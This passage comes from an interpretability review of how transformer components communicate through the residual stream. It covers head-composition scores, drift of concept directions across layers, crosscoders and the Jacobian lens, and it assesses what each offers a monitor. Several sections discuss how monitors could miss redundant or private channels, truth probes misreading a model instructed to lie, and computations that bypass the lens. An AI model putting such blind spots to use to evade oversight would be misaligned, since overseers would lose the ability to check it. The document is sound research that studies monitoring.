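Merullo and colleagues found the whole-head score too noisy to identify known partners, while Wang built an entire map from it. Standardising the score resolves only part of this disagreement. It makes pairs with different distributions of strength comparable, and it shows that their scores are not random noise. But Merullo and colleagues wanted to know which heads work together, and a $z$ of at least 2 is too common to establish that, since 47% of pairs in GPT-2 Small reach it.

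Wang therefore drew the map using a second, stricter comparison, which sets each pair's raw score against those of other pairs of the same version, separated by the same number of layers. Of 28,512 candidate connections between heads in GPT-2 Small, 1,051 stood out at an estimated false discovery rate of at most 5%. For each of the five induction heads, previous-token head 4.11 ranked first among all the heads that could write into that induction head's keys. The method used no information about induction to produce this ranking.

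Merullo and colleagues had found no dominant component for this same connection. Both results can be right if the information is spread over many directions. An inhibition head needs only one number to indicate which of two names to ignore, whereas a previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before. A channel that uses many directions would raise the whole-head score without any one component standing out. Neither paper tests this explanation.

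There is also a third position, between the two. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, trace the noise to the weighting by strength. A few strong directions can dominate the score even if they have nothing to do with the message. Their alternative, the projection kernel, gives each of a head's 64 directions equal weight:

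$$\text{PK}=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The angles $\theta_i$ come from pairing directions in one head's subspace with directions in the other's, starting with the closest match. If the two subspaces share exactly ten directions and are otherwise at right angles, the kernel is 10.

The two measures rank head pairs in GPT-2 Small similarly overall, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, which are the strong connections researchers want to find.

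Yamagiwa and colleagues tested which measure ranks heads with known functions higher, using 36 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. They scored each ranking between 0 and 1, where random guessing would get roughly 0.25. The composition score averaged 0.265 and the projection kernel 0.395. The projection kernel also did better in two other small models. The composition score reached 0.352 for keys, 0.227 for queries and 0.215 for values. This fits Merullo and colleagues' complaint about queries and values, as well as Wang's finding that recovery was best for keys.

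The kernel also gives a high score to the connection from inhibition head 8.10 to mover head 9.6 without splitting either head into components. Merullo and colleagues' deletions suggest why equal weighting helps here, since the strongest component of each inhibition head carried almost none of the message. But strength also affects how much of a signal gets through, so ignoring it discards relevant information, and Wang deliberately keeps it. The best choice probably depends on the channel. Splitting the heads or ignoring strength works better than the raw score for a narrow channel, but the raw score can be good enough for a broad one.

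### Removing parts of the map

Wang used a standard algorithm to group the heads of GPT-2 Small into densely connected communities. There were five, each spanning at least eight of the model's 12 layers. Dividing the model between layers would therefore split all five, although that had seemed the easiest way to satisfy the separability premise.

One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads. To test its role, Wang gave the model a block of 128 random tokens followed by a copy of that block. Only the first block can help predict the second, so the improvement in prediction from the first to the second measures induction. Wang then fixed the output of each of the 30 heads at its average, so that it no longer responded to the text. This removed 94.7% of the improvement, compared with 1.9% for random groups of 30 heads in the same layers.

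Disabling smaller groups shows how much the model can compensate:

| Heads disabled in GPT-2 Small | Share of induction lost |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1.9% |
| The other 24 heads in the community that aren't induction heads | 13.5% |
| These 25 heads together | 72.9% |
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |

Head 4.11 was the top-ranked writer into every induction head, but removing it alone has little effect on the model, probably because other heads do the same job. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports such redundancy in a two-layer model with three previous-token heads, each of which was enough by itself for at least one of the strongest induction heads to perform above chance. A monitor that recorded only the strongest channel could miss the same information arriving through another. The redundancy also suggests that single heads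 may be the wrong units of analysis, which is one reason some researchers decompose parameters across heads.

The experiment gives weaker evidence in some of the other five models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of 1,024 heads. Disabling it removed 97.1% of induction, but disabling a control group with the same number of heads in each layer removed 90.5%. Half of that control group had to come from the community, because some layers had too few other heads. Disabling an equally large group from outside the community removed only 2.9%. In GPT-Neo-125M, disabling random groups did nearly as much damage as disabling the community, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence.

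Wang next looked for directions that the whole model shares. For every possible direction in the stream, one can add up its squared coupling with all the heads' matrices and with the embedding and unembedding matrices. Wang took the ten perpendicular directions with the largest totals. Induction depends on knowing which token came before which, so Wang chose the two directions most closely connected to position relative to token content. Projecting them out of the stream before every layer, and again before the final output, abolished most induction in all six models tested:

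| Model | Share of induction lost | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 |

Deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. A subspace that takes up 0.05% of Pythia-6.9B's stream is therefore essential for induction, but the last column shows that it isn't specific to induction. A rise of 1.6 nats means the model typically gives the correct next token about a fifth of its former probability. A rise of 8.6 nats means less than a five-thousandth, so Pythia-6.9B has lost most of its ability to predict any kind of text.

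The two directions are more selective in the GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 Small, deleting the two directions in which activations vary most instead removed a similar share of induction (87.4%) but raised the loss by 7.0 nats. The Pythia result doesn't come purely from the weights, because the Pythia models have no position matrix and Wang had to estimate the position signal from activations.

Weights in somewhat larger models also point to shared channels. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for individual entries of the stream to which attention layers write unusually strongly. In LLaMA-2-7B, one entry stood out in all 32 layers, and LLaMA-1-7B had one too. Dewage and colleagues call these candidate write channels, but they did not delete them separately, so it isn't known whether the models depend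 on them.

### Possible channels and actual traffic

These maps show which messages could pass between components, but not which ones a model sends on a given text, because the attention pattern depends on the input. In a text without repetition, a previous-token head still labels every position with the token before it, but no label matches an induction head's query. The connection between the two heads still has the same score as in a text full of repetition.

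Wang made one direct comparison of these scores with activity on real text. GPT-2 Small has 2,066 pairs of neurons with a score of at least 0.5, when almost none would be expected by chance. On ordinary text, the activity of the two neurons in such pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This shows that the neurons are in use, but not that one influences the other, since both may respond to the same feature of the text.

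Merullo and colleagues investigated an unexpected connection they had found in the weights. Among the heads that write to mover head 9.9, head 8.3 had the highest-scoring component, though it isn't part of the known indirect-object circuit. Deleting that component barely affected the circuit. On other text, head 8.3 attended to words that could plausibly come next. After "I am reading the", for example, it gave about 35% of its attention to an earlier noun that suited the verb, such as "book", and about 5% to one that didn't. But when the researchers added a large signal along the component's output direction, the mover head's attention to the word head 8.3 had picked out rose only from 9% to 12% on average, and not consistently. Head 8.3's effect on the mover head therefore remained unclear.

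A low score doesn't rule out communication either, because the score covers only the direct route. Some known connections in the indirect-object circuit are missing from Yamagiwa and colleagues' map even when it includes the 30 strongest connections of each version. A monitor could use such a map to decide which channels to examine first, but it could not safely ignore the rest.

The weights also don't show what a message means. Merullo and colleagues used them to find the line along which an inhibition head writes, but had to run the model and move the signal along that line to learn that one end stood for the first name and the other for the second.

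## Whether a message keeps its form from layer to layer

Working out what a direction means takes effort, so it matters whether knowing how the model represents a concept after layer 5 also helps after layer 20.

Let $v_5$ and $v_{20}$ be the directions for one concept after those two layers. Three cases are possible:

| Case | Relation | What a monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The direction persists | $v_{20}\approx v_5$ | One dictionary for all layers |
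| The direction changes, but a fixed translation exists | $v_{20}\approx Mv_5$, with the same matrix $M$ for every concept | One dictionary, plus a translation for each boundary |
| Later layers compute something new from the concept | No such $M$ | A new dictionary |

The same matrix has to work for every concept, because for any two given vectors, some matrix will turn one into the other. Llama's month sums are an example of recomputation, since the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to "February".

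Whatever a component writes stays in the stream until another component removes it, but a concept's direction can still change because later layers can write the same concept along a different direction. Suppose an early component writes a concept with strength 1 along $(1,0)$, and a later MLP reads it and adds 1 along $(0,1)$. Comparing average activations with and without the concept now gives the direction $(1,1)$, which has a cosine of only 0.71 with the old one. A component that reads along $(1,0)$ still gets 1, apart from the effect of normalisation. A change in a concept's direction therefore doesn't prove that components that read along the old direction have lost the message.

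### How fast directions drift

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, measured this drift for 201 mathematical concepts in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A concept's vector was the average activation at the end of texts about it, minus the average over all concepts. The cosine between a concept's vectors in adjacent layers was 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity faded over ten or eleven layers. If each layer turned the vector by this much in a new direction, the cosine would be about 0.63 after four layers and 0.17 after fifteen, the distance from layer 5 to layer 20. Vectors made from randomly chosen texts drifted at the same rate, so the drift is a property of the residual stream and not of particular concepts.

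The relations between concepts hardly changed across layers. Gangloff compared the full table of similarities between concepts at different layers, and the tables agreed with a score of 0.98 to 0.99. This suggests that the whole arrangement rotates as a unit. To test whether the same linear map works for all concepts, Gangloff fitted one between two layers on three quarters of the concepts and applied it to the rest. For layers four apart, the mapped vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.91 with the actual vectors, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 without the map.

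These figures may be somewhat too good, because Gangloff used the same texts at every layer, so any peculiarity of the sample carries over from one layer to the next. The vectors are also noisy. In the middle layers, the reliability between two halves of a concept's texts was only about 0.70.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes the same pattern for directions that steer a model's attitude to risk. The directions rotate with depth, but the relations among them within any one layer hold. Averaging each direction over the layers before comparing them destroys those relations. One direction rotated less, keeping a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers, about half the depth of the models.

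The speed of the drift also varies with depth. *The Concept Allocation Zone* tracks the range of layers in which a concept takes shape, and *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares a concept's direction at the start and end of such a range. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.285, and the direction settled after the range ended. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation, the directions were stable in early layers and less stable in middle and late ones. A translation that works between two layers in one part of a model may therefore work poorly in another part.

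### When the meaning changes too

Translation can also fail because later layers use a concept for a different purpose. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. Under each instruction, they took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. The two differences were roughly parallel in the layers where true and false statements first separated, at right angles further on, and nearly opposite in the late layers.

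The early direction seems to represent whether the statement is true, and the late one seems to represent the answer the model is about to give. If so, a truth probe trained on late layers during honest answers would agree with the model's answer even when the model lies. A monitor that reads an earlier layer could avoid this mistake.

The effect also appeared outside of lying, when the model agreed with a user's false belief and when it had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's viewpoint. Yang and colleagues then took the average outputs of a few middle-layer attention heads during lying and inserted them into honest runs, which shifted both the answer and the direction. They conclude that the lie and the rotation have a common cause, not that the rotation produces the lie.

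### One dictionary for every layer

Concept vectors cover only the concepts that a researcher has chosen. To cover more, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single sparse autoencoder on the residual stream from all of a model's layers. Each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary, called a latent, is a single direction that can appear at any layer. The researchers expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active in later layers.

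To measure this, they recorded the layers at which each latent was active and calculated the variance of the layer number. Over 10 million tokens, the variance for a single latent was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents together, so most latents were active at many layers. But on any one token, a latent's variance was about 1% to 10% of its variance across all tokens, because it was usually active at a single layer.

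Both results can be true because a latent can be active at different layers on different tokens. Suppose it is active only at layer 2 on half of its tokens and only at layer 10 on the other half. The layer number then has a variance of 16 over all tokens but 0 within each token. This could happen if the concept is obvious from the word alone on some tokens, while on others attention first has to fetch information from an earlier sentence.

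A latent may turn off from one layer to the next because the concept's direction has drifted far enough that a different latent fits it better. The method may also exaggerate how often latents turn off, because the autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest for each activation and so may omit a feature that later layers can still read.

Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for drift with the tuned lens, which uses a trained linear map to translate each layer's activations into the format of the last layer (*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, 2023). Latents then stayed on for somewhat more layers within a token, but their spread over many tokens fell to between 37% and 41%. The translation didn't restore the persistence they had expected. This result isn't strong evidence against a shared translation, since the maps are trained to recover the model's final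 prediction and may miss features that affect it only indirectly.

### Matching separate dictionaries

One can instead train a separate SAE for each layer and look for corresponding features afterwards. The order of the entries is arbitrary, so feature 12 at one layer may correspond to feature 900 at the next. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, searched for the reordering $\pi$ that brings the two sets of directions closest together:

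$$\min_\pi\sum_i\big\|d_i^{(A)}-d_{\pi(i)}^{(B)}\big\|^2$$

Here $d_i^{(A)}$ is the direction of feature $i$ in layer $A$'s dictionary. The method needs only the SAE weights. Before matching, it rescales each direction by its feature's activation threshold to account for the residual stream's growth with depth.

Balagansky and colleagues matched features across the layers of Gemma 2 and had a language model compare written descriptions of the matched features. Almost no pairs had the same meaning before layer 10, but the number rose after that. They suspect the poor early matches are mainly due to the SAEs, which differ a great deal in how many features they activate in the early layers. The method is also biased against features that keep their meaning but change direction, because it compares directions without translating them between layers.

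A feature's meaning can change over many layers even when the feature closely matches its counterpart in each neighbouring layer. Researchers traced a feature for particle physics back from layer 24 to about layer 7 and found that its focus shifted from experiments and measurements in the earlier layers to theory in the later ones.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers but allows each feature to have a different direction in each of them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define it by

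$$f=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell E_\ell h_\ell+b\Big),\qquad \hat h_\ell=D_\ell f+b_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, $\hat h_\ell$ is its reconstruction and $f$ is the list of feature strengths. Each layer has its own encoder $E_\ell$ and decoder $D_\ell$, but all layers share $f$. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell\|h_\ell-\hat h_\ell\|^2+\sum_\ell\sum_i f_i\,\|D_{\ell,i}\|,$$

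where $D_{\ell,i}$ is feature $i$'s direction at layer $\ell$. The second term charges a feature for every layer in which it appears, in proportion to the length of its direction there. A feature that is useful in only three layers can save on this cost by shrinking to zero in the others.

A multi-layer SAE matches features across layers by their direction, whereas a crosscoder matches them by the inputs they are active on, so it can follow a feature whose direction changes between layers. A feature present in every layer of an 18-layer model would take up 18 entries in separate SAEs, but only one in a crosscoder. In a test on such a model, the crosscoder achieved a much lower loss than 18 SAEs with the same total number of features, although it needed about twice as much compute to reach a given loss.

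Most crosscoder features were strongest at one layer and weakened on either side, often gradually. Their directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still changed substantially, even between layers where the feature remained strong. Results from another crosscoder, trained on the input and output of a single MLP, may explain this change. The MLP seemed to pass on many features with the same meaning but in a different direction, as in the example with $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The researchers describe all these results as preliminary.

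A standard crosscoder combines all layers into one strength per feature, so a monitor can't use it to tell at which layer a concept appeared. In two-hop questions, that layer may determine whether the model can use the bridge. Variants that read from one layer and write to later ones, including the related cross-layer transcoder, avoid this problem.

### Features that only seem to span layers

A crosscoder feature can have a direction in every layer without drawing information from every layer. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on crosscoders for eight middle layers of four small models. The researchers blanked out one layer's activations at a time and measured how much each feature's strength changed. They then divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest, which gives a score from 1, if the feature depends on a single layer, to 8, if it depends on all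 layers equally. The average score was about 2, whereas the same calculation on the lengths of the directions gave more than 7.

This may partly reflect redundancy, since a crosscoder need not read a concept from eight layers if one is enough. Demou and colleagues therefore built the directions for all layers from a small set of shared factors. During training, they also blanked out each layer at random 5% of the time, so that features relying on one layer would sometimes fail. Together, these changes roughly doubled the score. The features that depended on the most layers represented concepts such as US states and cities, while those that depended on one layer detected digits or closing brackets. The number of features in Gemma 2 2B that a language model judged meaningful rose from 405 to 3,319.

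However, features that depend on more layers aren't necessarily more useful. The version with shared factors but no blanking did best on six text classification tasks, but its features still depended on only about two layers in the model where the scores were compared.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the dictionary further by allowing one entry per word. The network replaces a word's activation with a nearby entry from a fixed list, and a decoder then uses the entries to rebuild the activations found four layers later. The decoder also receives the original activations, so the entries don't have to carry the whole message, and the method doesn't show that a message between layers comes down to one concept per word.

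To test the entries, Garg and colleagues deleted the direction of the most important word's entry and measured how well a probe could still classify the text. For film reviews in RoBERTa, an older model, the probe's accuracy fell by 93%, to about 6%. Guessing would get about half of the reviews right, so the deletion mostly reversed the probe's answers instead of erasing the information. A version trained on a single layer lowered accuracy almost as much. Spanning layers helped much more on toxic comments, where accuracy fell by 33%, compared with 1% for the single-layer version. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy fell by only 2% to 13% on three datasets, and simple clustering produced larger drops on all three.

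### Deleting and swapping layers

If neighbouring layers used unrelated formats, swapping them should break a model. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions without retraining, but changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Changes near the end also did more damage than changes in the middle. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* had already reported that only the first layer was crucial when layers were deleted one at a time.

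Deletion is weak evidence about formats because it mainly shows how much the model needs a layer. According to a research summary from the AI company Zyphra, a model may have little need for its deeper layers because training doesn't make proper use of them. Swapping two layers is more informative because both still run, but each reads a stream in a state it never received in training. Swaps did less damage than deletions, so the moved layers must still have been contributing something useful. In the two models that Lad and colleagues examined more closely, most components also wrote much the same output before and after the move.

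Still, a swap moves each layer by only one place. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers is around 0.9, so a layer could work with its neighbour's input even if the format changed completely from the first layer to the last. The experiment is therefore equally consistent with a format that drifts slowly and one that stays fixed.

Lad and colleagues also found blocks of layers with similar activations, and propose that processing has four stages:

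| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join fragments into words and names | Attention goes mainly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out meaning from context | Probes for word meaning improve, peaking near the middle |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
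| Residual sharpening | Rule out unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The boundaries are approximate, and several stages can overlap within one layer. Gangloff found three blocks instead of four, with boundaries at about 25% and 70% of the depth in all four models.

Other evidence suggests that activations change by more than a rotation between stages. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises a study of five models in which activations took up the most dimensions in the middle layers. Middle-layer activations in one model could predict those in another, but not how the input or the later layers were represented. Surface details of the text became harder to recover in these layers, while grammar and meaning became easier.

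### How far the formats are stable

The argument that training pushes components towards shared formats holds up best for nearby layers in the middle of a model. There, a monitor could probably use one dictionary for a few neighbouring layers, or extend it further with fitted translations. Each translation would have to be checked on concepts not used to fit it, and the monitor would probably need a new dictionary at the boundaries between stages. It would also need test cases in which the model lies or takes another viewpoint, because a translation fitted only on honest answers could turn a correct reading of what is true into an incorrect one.

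The case for one format throughout the model is much weaker. A direction found at layer 5 is unlikely to be the main direction for the same concept at layer 20, and by then the concept may have become an answer or a next-token prediction. The averages also don't rule out private formats, which only a few components share. If two components used a private format in a channel as narrow as that of the inhibition heads, a similarity measure for the whole stream would hardly change.

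## Reading the stream in the model's own vocabulary

Every language model already contains a partial dictionary for its residual stream, the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Each row of $W_U$ is the direction for one token in the last layer. If earlier layers used the same directions, people could read those layers as words without training anything.

### The logit lens and its first repairs

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, assumes that they do. It takes the stream after layer $\ell$, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding:

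$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The output is a list of tokens with probabilities, roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) give an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The prompt asks for a colour, and the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". In the first 58% of the model's layers, the logit lens produces fragments such as "vah" and "valea". In later layers, the top token is first "Mars" and then "red".

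The early readings fail because the directions that represent concepts change with depth. In the earlier example, one layer writes a concept along $(1,0)$ and a later MLP copies it to $(0,1)$. If the concept is Mars and $W_U$ reads the token "Mars" along $(0,1)$, the logit lens gives "Mars" a score of 0 before the MLP runs and 1 afterwards.

The tuned lens, from 2023, inserts a learned translation, $A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell$, before the unembedding and trains it to match the model's final prediction. Linear shortcuts, a method from the same period, use regression to fit a translation from one layer's activations to a later layer's. The tuned lens predicts the model's output better than linear shortcuts do at every depth, but its training favors the final answer over the intermediate step that a monitor is meant to detect. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% of the way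 through the model, with "Mars" lower on the list. In the first third of the layers, nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a translation that they calculate from the model's own derivatives instead of training it:

1. Run the model on a text and choose a layer $\ell$ and a token position $t$.
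2. Work out how much a tiny change in each entry of the stream there would change each entry of the final stream, at $t$ and at every later position $t'$. These derivatives form a square matrix, the Jacobian.
3. Average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.
4. To read a new activation, multiply it by the average matrix and apply the model's usual final step.

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

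Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens again. In the small example with Mars, the final stream is $(h_1,\;h_1+h_2)$, so

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

and "Mars" gets a score of 1 even before the MLP has run.

The averaging keeps the lens from reading an intermediate concept as the answer it leads to. On a prompt about colours, strengthening the Mars direction makes "red" more likely. Few of the thousand texts are about the colours of planets, so that effect nearly vanishes from the average. The average mainly reflects the model's tendency to write "Mars" sooner or later when Mars is among its active concepts.

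Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, explains the difference from the tuned lens in a similar way. The tuned lens uses regression, which finds whatever usually accompanies a concept by the last layer, including conclusions the model has not yet drawn. A derivative measures the effect of adding a tiny amount of the concept, too little to trigger that further processing. Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, also points out that it matters to count the effect on later tokens, since versions restricted to the current token were only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's tests. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the lens mathematically and describe its output as an expectation over the model's upcoming outputs, made up of a few concepts over a short horizon.

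Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts whose unstated intermediate concepts they knew. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept most reliably on all six. It beat the logit lens modestly on two-hop questions and word associations, and substantially on the other four sets, which included arithmetic and rhyme. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but that doesn't matter for finding intermediate concepts.

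The method needs little data or compute. A lens fitted on ten texts beat both older lenses, and Nanda reports fitting one to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight GPUs. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* lets anyone browse readings from open models.

### The J-space

Each token has a direction at every layer, called its J-lens vector, which is the token's row of $W_UJ_\ell$. Because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, combinations of these vectors may produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Any other activation splits into the nearest such sum, called its J-space component, and a remainder.

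The remainder is by far the larger part. J-lens vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in the activations than the same number of random directions did. The slope experiments showed that reconstruction is a poor guide to what a model uses, so this low figure is not a good reason to dismiss the vectors.

The readings are meaningful only in some layers. In Sonnet 4.5, they are mostly noise in the first third, carry abstract content from about 38% to 92% of the depth, and then switch to the next token. Barez and colleagues call this middle range the "J-space", but in the original definition every layer has a J-space, and it acts as a workspace in the middle range. Gurnee and colleagues take the term "workspace" from a theory of consciousness and use it to mean a small shared store that many parts of the model read from and write to.

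The lens may simply fail in early layers, so the researchers looked for the same boundary without it. They replaced a country's embedding in ordinary sentences with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From around 38% of the model's depth, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. Something does change at that depth, but the experiment doesn't rule out that earlier layers hold content in a form the lens can't read.

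About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position, but they don't represent 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, the readings contained about six of the words at any moment when pooled across layers, but only one or two in any single layer. When all 80 words on a list belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared in the readings within the first few items, before the model had reached most of them. After "shark", the readings contained "whale" and "submarine". A word in the readings may therefore reflect a general area of meaning rather than something the model has read or concluded.

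The weights give some reason to think of this as a shared format. In the middle range, the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but amplified the output directions of single neurons no more than random ones. Some attention heads also copy J-lens vectors between positions with unusual fidelity. The argument that components should converge on common formats had little support for whole activations, but these results suggest that it may hold for a small part of them.

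### Can the model report and control what is there?

To test reporting, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the readings. They then exchanged the strengths of two J-lens vectors, here those for "Soccer" and "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". If $V=[v_s\;v_t]$ holds the two vectors and $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, the swap is

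$$c=V^\dagger h,\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. If "Soccer" has strength 3 and "Rugby" 0.5, they become 0.5 and 3, and everything at right angles to the two vectors stays as it was.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because J-lens vectors are by construction the directions that make a model say certain words. A harder test starts from a concept direction found in another way. For each concept, the researchers averaged activations from the prompt "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for other concepts. Only 6 to 7% of the variance of such a direction lay in the J-space, yet swapping that part worked far better than swapping the rest at equal strength. They repeated the comparison on two-hop questions, with directions averaged from prompts that implied the same bridge in different ways:

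| What the swap exchanges | Naming an item: new item reaches the top five | Two-hop question: answer changes to match |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of a separately found direction | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of that direction | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, while holding the concept's J-space strengths fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row matters most. What little the remainder achieved, it achieved mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

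Models can also hold a concept in the stream while doing something else. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly, and "orange" was the top reading in the middle of the word "crookedly". When it was told to work out $3^2-2$ instead, "nine" appeared in the readings from middle layers and "seven" in those from later ones, but the model wrote neither number.

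However, this control is crude. Mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the readings almost as often as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept had little effect, but calling it irrelevant to the task reduced its presence. If a monitor finds "weapon" in the readings, the word may be there only because the prompt mentioned it.

In a related experiment, the researchers gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the readings. They also ran a probe for real Python code, with its J-space component removed so that it measured only the rest of the activation, and its output did not change. The J-space seems to hold the idea the model is working with, which can differ from what it has detected in the text.

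### Reasoning through the J-space

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the middle layers, and when they swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. If the swapped-in vector only promoted its own word, the model would have output "ant" instead. On 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

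Nanda considers another explanation. In the unembedding, "Paris" might be close to "France" plus a general direction for capitals. A model could then work out "something French" and "a capital" in parallel and add them, without an intermediate step, and swapping "France" for "China" would also insert part of "Beijing". If swaps of the intermediate and swaps of the answer both worked by changing the same general French component, they should have taken effect at the same layers. But in Claude, swaps of the intermediate took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth.

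The intermediate results of longer calculations appear in the right order. When Opus 4.5 computed $(4+17)\times2+7$ without writing any steps, 21 reached the top of the readings first, 42 followed about 8% of the depth later, and 49 came only in the final layers. In a rhyming couplet, replacing the planned last word "fight" with "light" changed both the rhyme and the word before it, from "coming" to "morning", which shows that the plan was already influencing earlier words in the line.

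Many computations can also use the same entry. The researchers made the same swap, replacing "France" with "China", in prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, and the answers changed to those for China. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases and number swaps in none of 48 at normal strength. The swaps that failed involved concepts with weak J-lens readings beforehand.

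### Computations that go around it

The same experiments also show a limit of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings for every task, so the readings did not show which tasks used it.

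In a second experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued text with fixed line lengths, which requires keeping track of how many characters it has written. No number appeared in the readings while it did so, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model can use a variable for routine work without bringing it into the J-space, and can bring the same variable in when it needs it to answer a question.

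Removing the J-space contents shows roughly which tasks depend on them. The researchers deleted the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding an answer in a text hardly suffered. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell to near zero under the heaviest deletion, and translation, summaries and sonnets got much worse. School mathematics held up far better when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, as one would expect if the text can hold the intermediate results instead.

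The division is partly encouraging for the monitoring proposal, because unfamiliar, multi-step reasoning depends most on the J-space and is also what one would most like to detect. But Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict whether a new task will use the J-space. They warn that training could turn a misaligned behaviour into a routine that bypasses it, as counting characters does.

### What the reviewers and replicators found

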